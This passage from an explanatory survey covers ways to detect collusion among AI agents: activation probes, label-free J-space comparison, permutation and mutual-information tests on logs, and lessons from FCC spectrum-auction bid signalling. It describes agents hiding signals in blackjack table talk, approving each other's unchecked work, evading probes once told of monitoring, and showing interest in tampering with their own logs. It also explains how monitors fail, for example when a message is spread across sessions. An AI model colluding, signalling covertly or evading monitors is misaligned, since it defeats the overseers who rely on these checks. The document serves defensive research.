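4. They scored new agents by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

The score is s = Σ zₖdₖ, where zₖ is the rescaled activation in position *k* and dₖ is its weight. If there were only two positions, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with rescaled activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.2, and one with −0.5 and 0.5 would score −0.1. A higher score means the agent's activity looks more like that of the colluders in the training data.

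The monitor requires access to an agent's activations, but not to its instructions or private messages. A company can record activations if it developed the model or runs an open-weight one itself, but a customer who uses a closed model through an online interface cannot.

To judge a group, the monitor has to combine the scores of its members. Rose and colleagues compared five methods on groups of four agents. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score. Deception Split assumes that two agents are colluding and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.2, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, Peak Suspicion gives 2.2 and Deception Split gives 2.0. If a sensitive topic raises everyone's scores to between 1.8 and 2.2, Peak Suspicion still gives 2.2, but Deception Split falls close to zero. The other methods combine several features of the scores, feed all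 the agents' activations into another classifier, or measure how similar the activations are.

HELIOS, the team's framework for such monitoring, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses: nobody is colluding, or some unknown group is. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of evidence. An agent's highest score over time is best for catching rare but obvious collusion, while its total score is best for catching constant but faint collusion. HELIOS also includes a method for accumulating evidence round by round while limiting false alarms, but the team has not yet tested it.

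### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Rose and colleagues tested the probes on NARCBench, their three-part benchmark. Core has 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine and hiring. Four agents discuss two options and vote, and in the collusion runs two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option. Transfer covers six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing. In Stego, one blackjack player uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner whether the remaining cards are favourable.

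The researchers trained the probes only on Core. With all four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out fields and at least 0.99 on blackjack. But the best method varied, and an operator would not know in advance which to choose. The average score across all five methods ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 on blackjack and from 0.64 to 0.87 on Transfer. On one kind of task, Peak Suspicion scored only 0.12 with GPT-OSS-20B, so it usually ranked innocent groups as more suspicious than colluding ones.

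The blackjack messages were harder for text monitors to detect. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 colluding games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 11 when given examples from Core and all 20 when given examples of hidden messages at a blackjack table, with no false alarms either time. A text monitor could therefore match the probes, but only when given examples of the kind of collusion it had to detect.

The results on Transfer were much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The 1% figure is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 innocent runs. A detector that flagged none of them could still flag about 8% of innocent runs in the long run.

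Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had not been told to collude. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough information for a proper check. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents put the collusion into words in only two of those. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded or shown poor judgement, so wrong labels may partly explain the low scores. The team also simulated OpenAI's message board, but only four agents posted solutions in 1,152 runs, too few to test the probes properly.

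### What pairs of agents have in common

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of collusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) therefore looked, without labels, for anything that two agents' activity had in common. It used the Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The lens estimates how a small change in a model's activations would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a list of words that the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. The J-space is the activity that a small number of these words can describe. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

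Molinari and Bettineschi's method, J-PACT, calculates each word's share of an agent's J-space activity. For each pair of agents, it takes the geometric mean of their two shares, then subtracts the average geometric mean for pairs that combine one of them with another agent. Suppose a word has a 16% share in two agents and a 1% share in the other two. The geometric mean is 0.16 for the first two agents and √(0.16 × 0.01) = 0.04 for each mixed pair, so the difference is 0.12. If all four agents had a 16% share, the difference would be zero. J-PACT averages these differences over many words, layers and rounds, and judges the group by its highest-scoring pair.

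The table gives average AUROCs over four models.

| Part of NARCBench | J-PACT, without labels | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Core: committees | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Stego: hidden messages at blackjack | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Transfer: other kinds of work | 0.519 | 0.729 |

J-PACT did little better than guessing on Transfer, where it had only one observation of each agent. The lack of observations is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because J-PACT scored 0.78 on committees and 0.88 on blackjack with one observation. The agents in Transfer also had different jobs, and two honest code reviewers may share concepts that the developer whose code they review does not. J-PACT works only if innocent agents have similar roles and all the agents run the same model. In a group of four, it can divide the agents into two pairs but cannot tell which pair is colluding.

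Both members of each colluding pair had received secret instructions to collude, so J-PACT might have detected the effect of those instructions rather than a shared plan. The same objection applies to the labelled probes.

### Agents that refused to collude

In the earlier tests of probes, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent went on to do. Rose and colleagues had tried to rule out shortcuts by varying the wording and by training a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. The control probe failed, as it should have, but since neither half had received the instruction, its failure did not show whether the other probes were detecting it.

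In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that were told to collude and refused. They reused NARCBench's committee scenarios and wrote 36 more in which a board reviews a software change. The agents discuss the choice for four rounds and then vote. Colluders get a private instruction to steer the group towards the worse option, and a private channel if they have partners. Refusers get the same instruction and invitation, plus a note saying that they have declined, and they refuse in the private channel.

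Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers, even after training on the new data. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) that flags agents whose activations differ from a normal average. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents in ordinary discussions. Both detectors were mainly responding to the instruction.

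Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe, with refusers among the innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, and before the vote it detected 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe might have been responding to the refusers' note, so the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the agents' prompts and recalculated the activations for the same public messages. The probe's AUROC then fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

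The fall was smaller in the code reviews, to 0.75, and with two other models, to 0.77 and 0.80. The shortened prompts were unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the fall. Other evidence also suggests that the instruction mattered most. The probe flagged 59% of runs in which the agents had received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the worse option. When Mohsin and Rahman ran the probe during discussions, it usually raised the alarm in the round when the instruction arrived.

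Votes can inflate a detector's score too. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, because the researchers counted collusion as successful only if every colluder had voted that way. When groups were scored before the vote, the rule found nothing and the AUROC of text monitors fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scored its committees after the vote, but Rose and colleagues' revised paper describes using activations from the three rounds of discussion before the vote, so this criticism may apply only to an earlier version.

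The comparison also put text monitors at a disadvantage. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote, so a text monitor had little to detect. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe did better largely because the agents' activations reflected an instruction that was hidden from the text monitor.

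Lie detectors for single models have a similar weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for lies that researchers had instructed models to tell, but 0.53 to 0.72 for lies that models told unprompted. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the model's response made no claim that could be a lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance, but that paper offers a more favourable explanation, that such probes detect an intention to deceive.

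### Evidence of choices and hidden goals

Mohsin and Rahman ran two further experiments to test whether a probe could detect more than the instruction to collude. In the first, they gave agents the same instruction but told them that the decision was theirs. They then trained a new probe to separate the agents that colluded from those that refused. Since both groups had the same prompt, the probe could not rely on the instruction to tell them apart.

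In the second, nobody told the agents to collude. After removing the instructions, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. In a pilot, agents trained on colluders' replies voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while those trained on honest replies never did.

The table compares the new probe with the earlier one, which was trained on instructed collusion. Each value is an AUROC for separating the two groups of agents.

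| Groups of agents | Probe trained on instructed collusion | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, with full prompts | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, without the instruction or private messages | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents trained to collude and agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.928 |

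The 0.98 may overstate how well the new probe detects a decision, because agents that joined had often said so in the private channel, and those messages were still in their prompts. The probe's worst false alarms were on agents that had coordinated privately for honest reasons. The 0.73 comes from a stricter test in which only the public messages still differed, so an agent's choice left some trace in what it wrote publicly. But even the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more examples of free choices did not help.

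The AUROC of 0.995 is the best evidence that a probe can detect a collusive goal when agents haven't been instructed to collude. The AUROC was still 0.991 on messages written before any of the colluding agents had publicly argued for the worse option. But fine-tuning might have changed the colluders' style as well as their goal, so the probe may be partly detecting style. The alarm threshold also did not transfer well. The earlier probe flagged every group trained to collude, but also 21% of groups with honest training. The new probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

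Other results support the idea that probes can detect goals. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes identified the hidden goals of specially trained models, except for one that deliberately did badly at maths. Mohsin and Rahman also removed the activity their earlier probe relied on from colluders as they wrote. This reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while removing random activity did not reduce it. The model therefore seems to use this activity when it colludes, but adding it to refusers did not make them collude.

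These experiments don't show whether probes can detect collusion that agents start on their own. On recorded episodes of the kind in which agents approved each other's unchecked work, Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents in those episodes colluded openly, unlike those in Rose and colleagues' runs.

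Agents may also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal activity, the share of attempts the monitor caught fell from 87% to 71%. That share fell to 55% when they also told colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but they did not test agents trained to defeat the probe.

### What a probe can show about signalling

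An agent can get a high probe score without sending or receiving a signal. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the probe flagged a lone "colluder" every time, although that agent had no partner to signal to. If two agents both score highly, they may share an aim because they received the same instruction or training. An operator would have good reason to investigate them, but would still need to find a channel and show that one agent's behaviour affected the other.

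Molinari and Bettineschi's work on blackjack comes closer to detecting a signal. They examined the receiving player's activations just after it had read its partner's table talk. Words associated with the true state of the cards appeared in 41% of hands when the cards were unfavourable, 54% when they were neutral and 62% when they were favourable. When the same player read the same messages under honest instructions, the words for any given state appeared in at most 10% of hands. The player's activations therefore contained information that it could extract from the messages because it knew the code.

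The researchers then swapped the activity associated with "hot" and "negative", the labels for favourable and unfavourable cards. After the swap, the player read 57% of unfavourable hands as favourable, up from 2%. Swapping the activity associated with random words had no such effect. This shows that the player used the activity for the two labels to decode the message. But the researchers had set up the collusion themselves and knew which information to look for.

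Nearly all these tests used written discussions, and none covered pauses or the load on a shared machine. If a receiver sees timestamps in its prompt, an operator could test whether a longer pause shifts its activations towards the pattern they show when it knows of a missed payment. The test would need labelled examples and the same care to keep other clues out of the prompt. If the receiver measures the delay with a separate program, its model's activations may show no trace of the signal until the model receives the result.

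As with replayed decisions, access is a problem when the agents belong to different companies, because neither company can read the internal activity of the other's model. The companies could share scores, or give an outside evaluator access to both models, but J-PACT would still not work if the two models were different. Detectors that use only the agents' behaviour do not need this access.

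## Searching the logs of many agents

An investigator may have only logs, either because the agents belong to companies that won't share their models or because nobody saved the agents' state when the run ended. Comparing the actions, tool calls and timestamps of many agents can still reveal patterns that would not appear in any one agent's transcript. Investigators of human collusion often work from similar records. In one well-documented case, companies hid a code in the last digits of their bids.

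### Codes in spectrum auctions

In the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to auction licences for radio spectrum. In one auction, from August 1996 to January 1997, 153 registered bidders competed for 1,479 licences over 275 rounds. After each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars. Bids were often in the millions, so the last three digits added almost nothing to the price, and some companies used them to write the number of a market.

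*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between USWest and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. After the two companies had outbid each other for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder since round 24. USWest used the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was punishment for competing for Rochester. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to retake Waterloo, $58,000 more than its earlier bid. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another market that McLeod wanted, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

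The FCC and the Department of Justice noticed such bids during the auction. Cramton and Schwartz, who advised the department, later searched all 23,157 bids with a program that treated a bid as possible retaliation if it met three conditions:

- The bidder had not bid in that market during the previous ten rounds.
- The bid displaced a company that had outbid the bidder elsewhere in the previous two rounds.
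- The bidder had bid for the contested licence within two rounds of the suspected retaliation.

The program flagged 559 bids after round 40. The researchers checked these by hand, along with earlier bids that ended in market numbers, and accepted 37 bouts of retaliation. They admit that some of their criteria were subjective and that the apparent signals might be coincidences.

The digits alone were weak evidence. There were 493 markets, so a random three-digit ending would match one of them almost half the time. More than 1,500 bids ended in 1, probably because the bidders hoped to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. In earlier auctions, the telephone company GTE had ended its bids with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad. In this auction, NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, which was also a market number but seems to have been only a signature. USWest's bids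 were suspicious because the digits, the licence in dispute and the timing all matched.

The FCC responded with "click-box" rules, which made bidders pick one of nine set increases instead of choosing the digits of their bids freely. Three free digits can carry about 10 bits, enough to name any of the 493 markets, but a choice among nine increases carries at most 3.2 bits, and the larger increases are expensive.

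But retaliation did not depend on the digits. In the 37 bouts, companies won the licence they wanted 12 of the 23 times they used market numbers and seven of the 14 times they did not. A sudden bid on a rival's licence was often clear enough without them. The FCC also tried anonymous bidding, which makes it harder for a company to tell who outbid it and therefore whom to punish. Anonymity made bidders' actions less visible during the auction, according to *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008).

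### Two tests for dependence

Cramton and Schwartz knew what a code might look like because the market numbers were public. Investigators of AI agents usually have no such list and must look for statistical dependence instead. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava found that the mutual information between players' actions was a good indicator of collusion in repeated games such as rock–paper–scissors, and they extended the method to poker (*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, 2022).

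Suppose two players secretly cooperate against a third at rock–paper–scissors. If both choose independently at random, the mutual information between their moves is zero. If the first chooses at random and the second always copies the first, the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the second copies the first half the time and otherwise chooses at random, their moves match two-thirds of the time and the mutual information is about 0.33 bits.

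Most agents' logs resemble records of poker more than of rock–paper–scissors. Poker players take turns and respond to the same bets, which gives them innocent reasons to act alike, whereas rock–paper–scissors players move simultaneously and can't react to each other's current move.

Independent agents will also appear slightly dependent in a short log. If one agent can take *r* actions, the other can take *c*, and the log has *n* observations, the expected mutual information from chance alone is roughly

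(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

This is about 0.03 bits for 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors. For two agents that each choose among 20 tools, it is about 0.26 bits after 1,000 steps, which is not far below the figure for the player who copied half the time.

A permutation test measures the effect of chance directly. Suppose two agents each assess the same 100 loan applications. The first makes a long pause on 50 of them, the second refuses 50, and the long pauses and refusals coincide on 35. The investigator then:

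1. keeps both lists but shuffles which pause goes with which decision;
2. counts how often long pauses and refusals now coincide;
3. repeats this several thousand times; and
4. compares the real count with the shuffled ones.

The shuffled logs would average 25 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The real count of 35 is about four standard deviations above that average.

Ghanem proposes a version that shuffles which agent goes with which outcome, such as the winner of each round of an auction. If the agents are interchangeable and none are colluding, swapping them should not matter. But agents are often not interchangeable. A supplier with lower costs will win more often than its rivals even without collusion, and a simple shuffle would make that look suspicious.

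### Dependence without a signal

The two loan agents read the same applications, which might explain why the second often refused the ones on which the first paused. Suppose 50 of the applicants had missed a payment, and the first agent paused on 40 of their applications while the second refused 40. Of the other 50 applications, the first paused on ten and the second refused ten. If the agents worked independently within each group, we would expect a pause and a refusal on the same application 32 times in the first group and twice in the second. The total of 34 is almost the same as the 35 in the log.

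To control for this, the investigator can shuffle only among applications with the same payment record, provided both agents were allowed to see that record. If only the first agent was allowed to see it, this control would hide the evidence, because a leak would produce refusals that follow missed payments. The investigator should therefore control for information that both agents could legitimately see, but not for the secret itself.

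A shared clock can also make agents look coordinated, for example if they all start work on the hour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) removes each agent's trend over time before testing for coordination. It then shuffles blocks of time, which breaks all but short-term links between agents. In a separate check, it swaps the agents' guesses within each round, which breaks any link to a particular agent's role. Comparing the two checks helps separate agents that adapt to each other from agents that have different fixed roles.

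Agents may also resemble each other because of who made or owns them. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared agents with their human owners on 43 features of behaviour, then shuffled the pairings 10,000 times. On 37 of the features, agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain. The correlation for how much they discussed cryptocurrency was only 0.17, but this was 17 standard deviations above the shuffled average. Two agents with the same owner could therefore resemble each other without exchanging anything, and in a large data set even a weak resemblance can look like overwhelming evidence of a link between them.

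The best control for a shared model is a comparison agent that could not have received the signal. The investigator pairs the suspected sender's log with the log of another copy of the receiver's model that did the same task at a similar time but had no route to the sender. If the sender's behaviour predicts the comparison agent's actions as well as it predicts the receiver's, a shared cause is the likelier explanation. Unlike controlling for the secret, this comparison does not hide evidence of a real leak, because the comparison agent never learned the secret.

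A statistical test can also miss communication that is plain to a reader. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed logs from the public wiki where OpenAI's agents had posted messages. Using a 24-hour window, it found 42,362 candidate pairs of edits. In 92% of them the two edits came from different agents, but most pairs would in any large group. Compared with 2,000 shuffled versions of the log, edits by the same agent clustered together more than expected, and the result was the same at two higher thresholds of activity. Yet the posts show agents addressing one another and sharing answers.

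### Audits of cooperating agents

The harm from collusion is easier to measure if the investigator knows what good cooperation would look like. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks with a known shared score, such as assigning software jobs. Agents discussed the jobs publicly, then each chose one. In some runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel. Nobody told them to collude, and their instructions were otherwise the same.

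The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. They subtracted the average regret of the two agents with the channel from the average regret of the others. A positive difference means the pair did better for themselves than the others did. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

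They tested 19 models, each on the same ten set-ups with and without the channel. The table shows the average effect of adding it.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score for the conversations | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Pair's advantage over the other agents | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The agents' conversations therefore looked more collusive, but there was no reliable sign that the pair gained from them. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini, the advantage rose by an average of 2.18 across 50 paired runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues call this result exploratory because they had picked the model for its high score in the first test.

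The rise in conversation scores is also hard to interpret. In one message that the researchers present as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicates, which an operator might welcome. They also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra way to communicate. When three people rated 36 of the conversations, the model's scores agreed fairly well with theirs on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, but less well on questions about manipulation.

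The study still shows the risk of relying on one kind of record. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, so an investigator who read only their messages would overestimate the harm. The same investigator would miss other agents that gained an advantage without saying anything the model flagged as suspicious. But the method requires knowing which two agents to suspect and what goal they share, and an investigator searching a large log rarely knows this.

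*Audit the Whisper*, a 2025 paper by Tailor, tests for collusion among fixed groups of agents over repeated runs. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as combining several text-based tests into one that accumulates evidence. According to Ghanem, it relies partly on mutual information and was tried only on agents without tools, against codes from a fixed family. Agents with tools have more places to hide a message.

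### A proposal to combine the evidence

In August 2026, Ghanem proposed a detector meant to cover more of the places where agents could hide signals. It combines mutual information across runs, a permutation test, and statistics on wording, timing and tool calls. A trained classifier turns these into one score, and the alarm threshold is set using control runs. Agents would have to make all these features look normal at once to avoid detection.

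The planned tests involve groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents that bid for contracts, review proposals or check software. After each round, an automated attacker would look for a signalling code that lowers the detector's score while still getting the message through. This would be a more demanding test than one with a fixed code, but Ghanem labels the results in the paper as placeholders and says that real results must replace them. There is therefore no evidence yet that the combined detector works.

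The paper's theoretical limit does not depend on those results. If ε is the relative entropy between innocent and signalling logs, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and α is the false-alarm rate, then

share of signalling cases caught ≤ α + √(ε/2).

Suppose the whole log differs from one without signalling by 0.005 nats. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector could catch more than 6% of signalling cases. If the monitor sees only a random quarter of the agents' messages, and the messages are independent, the limit falls to 3.5%.

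If a monitor starts afresh with each session, agents can evade it by spreading a message over several sessions, each of which looks almost normal. Ghanem suggests linking sessions through stable agent identifiers and testing them together. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little to test such monitors on.

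The threshold could also become unreliable when the agents' work changes. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set to give a chosen false-alarm rate on one group of prompts gave a different rate when they reworded the prompts. Their detector used internal activity, but any threshold based on control runs is reliable only if those runs resemble normal work.

### False alarms among a thousand agents

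A test that works well on one suspected pair of agents can produce an overwhelming number of false alarms if an operator runs it on every pair. A system of 1,000 agents contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so one round of testing at a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 5,000 pairs that were not signalling. If ten pairs were signalling and the test caught them all, only about one in 500 flagged pairs would be a true detection. The problem grows with group size, because 1,000 agents can form about 166 million groups of three.

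Repeating the test on fresh logs helps if the errors are independent. The next table assumes that the test catches 80% of signalling pairs each time and that the operator investigates only pairs flagged in every round. The last column adds 500 innocent pairs that the test always flags because they share a schedule.

| Rounds of testing | Signalling pairs caught | Innocent pairs flagged, independent errors | Innocent pairs flagged, with 500 on a shared schedule |
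|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | about 5,000 | about 5,500 |
| 2 | 64% | about 50 | about 550 |
| 3 | 51% | about 0.5 | about 500 |

After three rounds, chance errors have almost disappeared, but the pairs with a shared schedule remain, and the operator has missed nearly half of the signalling pairs. Pooling the logs before testing would usually miss fewer signalling pairs than requiring an alarm in every round, but excluding the pairs with a shared schedule would still require a different test.

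A stricter threshold takes much more computation to test. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole population below 5%, the operator could require each pair to pass a threshold of about one in 10 million. A permutation test would need about 10 million shuffles per pair to reach that level, or about 5 trillion in total. The operator can reduce this total by using a few hundred shuffles to discard most pairs and running the longer calculation only on the rest.

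Competition authorities also work in stages. *Detecting Cartels* describes screening as triage that identifies suspicious markets, followed by verification and prosecution. For agents, the second stage could be a partner and outsider test, if the operator can rerun the receiver. If this test had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 50 of 5,000 innocent pairs would still be flagged. If the agents are still running, the operator could instead block the suspected route for some randomly chosen pairs and see whether the dependence disappears.

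Operators can also test fewer pairs. If the 1,000 agents run on 100 machines with ten on each, only 4,500 pairs share a machine, and a search for signalling through shared hardware can be limited to those. A 1% false-alarm rate would then flag about 45 innocent pairs. Research on human collusion can help operators decide which groups to check first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that collusion is easier when a few actors meet repeatedly, can observe each other and have clear mutual gains.

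Screening can miss collusion even when the records are good, so a clean result does not mean that nobody is colluding. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* tested existing fraud detectors on two realistic data sets of reviewers' requests for papers to review. In one of them, colluders who escaped detection could get assigned up to 30% of the papers written by other members of their ring.

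### Records worth keeping

An operator must decide what to log before it knows which channel the agents might use. These logs would support most of the tests described so far.

| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Each agent's private inputs | Test whether its behaviour depends on a secret |
| Start and finish times from one accurate clock | Compare delays across agents |
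| Reads as well as writes of files, queues and shared stores | Establish which agents could have received a signal |
| The machine, cache and login that each agent used | Rule out pairs with no shared resource |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | Look for choices between equivalent actions |
| Model version, full prompts and saved state | Rerun a decision with a different message |
| Stable identifiers for agents | Combine weak evidence across sessions |

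A note left by one agent passes on information only when another agent reads it, but operators often log changes to shared resources and not reads, which makes receivers hard to trace. The agents being monitored should not be able to edit the log, since many of the agents on OpenAI's message board showed an interest in tampering with their own records.

The short entries take little storage. If 1,000 agents each take 10,000 steps a day and each entry is a kilobyte, the log grows by 10 gigabytes a day. Saving a 100-kilobyte prompt at every step would raise that to a terabyte. An operator could keep the short entries for a long time and the full prompts for a few weeks, but it could then no longer rerun older decisions. Ghanem's detector would work on stored logs, so it would use computing power without slowing the agents.

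Logs also create a privacy risk because they collect confidential data in one place. Removing names may not be enough to hide an owner's identity, because the agents in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* closely resembled their owners. Operators can replace text with categories and restrict access to the originals, but the wrong categories will destroy evidence. For example, rounding times to the nearest second hides differences of a tenth of a second between pauses.

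### Who can see across companies

When two companies' agents deal with each other, one company knows what its agent was trying to keep secret, and the other knows what its own agent did next. Neither company can test for a link between the secret and the later actions without the other's records.

A marketplace or tool provider that serves both agents can record their messages and calls, timed by the same clock, much as the FCC recorded every bid in its spectrum auctions. It would not normally see the agents' private instructions or internal activity. It could therefore find that two suppliers' prices move together, but might not be able to rule out that both were responding to the same costs.

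A trusted auditor could fill this gap. Each company would send it coded records, such as "secret type 2" and "action type 5", with timestamps and a common case number. The auditor could then run a permutation test without learning what the codes stand for. Companies would have to agree on the codes in advance and could still supply false records.

An overseer can see more than the agents can. In an anonymous auction, the auctioneer knows who made each bid, but rival bidders don't. Operators could similarly hide each agent's identity and the exact times of its actions from the other agents, while keeping both in the log.

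### When to separate agents instead

Searching logs offers little protection when leaking a single yes-or-no fact could cause immediate harm. If agents handling such facts do not need to share a machine, cache or workspace, separating them is better than monitoring them. Separation is also better when the agents belong to different companies and nobody can combine their logs.

When agents have to interact, operators can limit their choices, as the FCC did with bids. Fixed formats and a standard order for lists would remove many choices that don't affect the work. The main drawback is less flexibility, and agents could still signal through choices that do affect the work, just as some companies retaliated without using market numbers.

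Operators can also reduce what agents gain by colluding. In the spectrum auction, the six companies that regularly signalled paid $2.50 per person covered for licences in two of the three groups, while other bidders paid $4.34. Part of this gap came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. In the third group, where there was more competition, the two sets of bidders paid almost the same. After allowing for differences between markets, the researchers found that the signalling companies got a discount there too, but a smaller one than in the other two groups. For AI agents, operators could avoid rewarding an agent and its checker for the same result, or draw the checker at random from a large pool.

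In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues found that colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that distributed supplies. An operator with a limited budget could therefore isolate that agent first and have another system check its decisions against the hospital's actual stocks. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) likewise includes containment among the options for regulators who cannot deal with collusion more directly.
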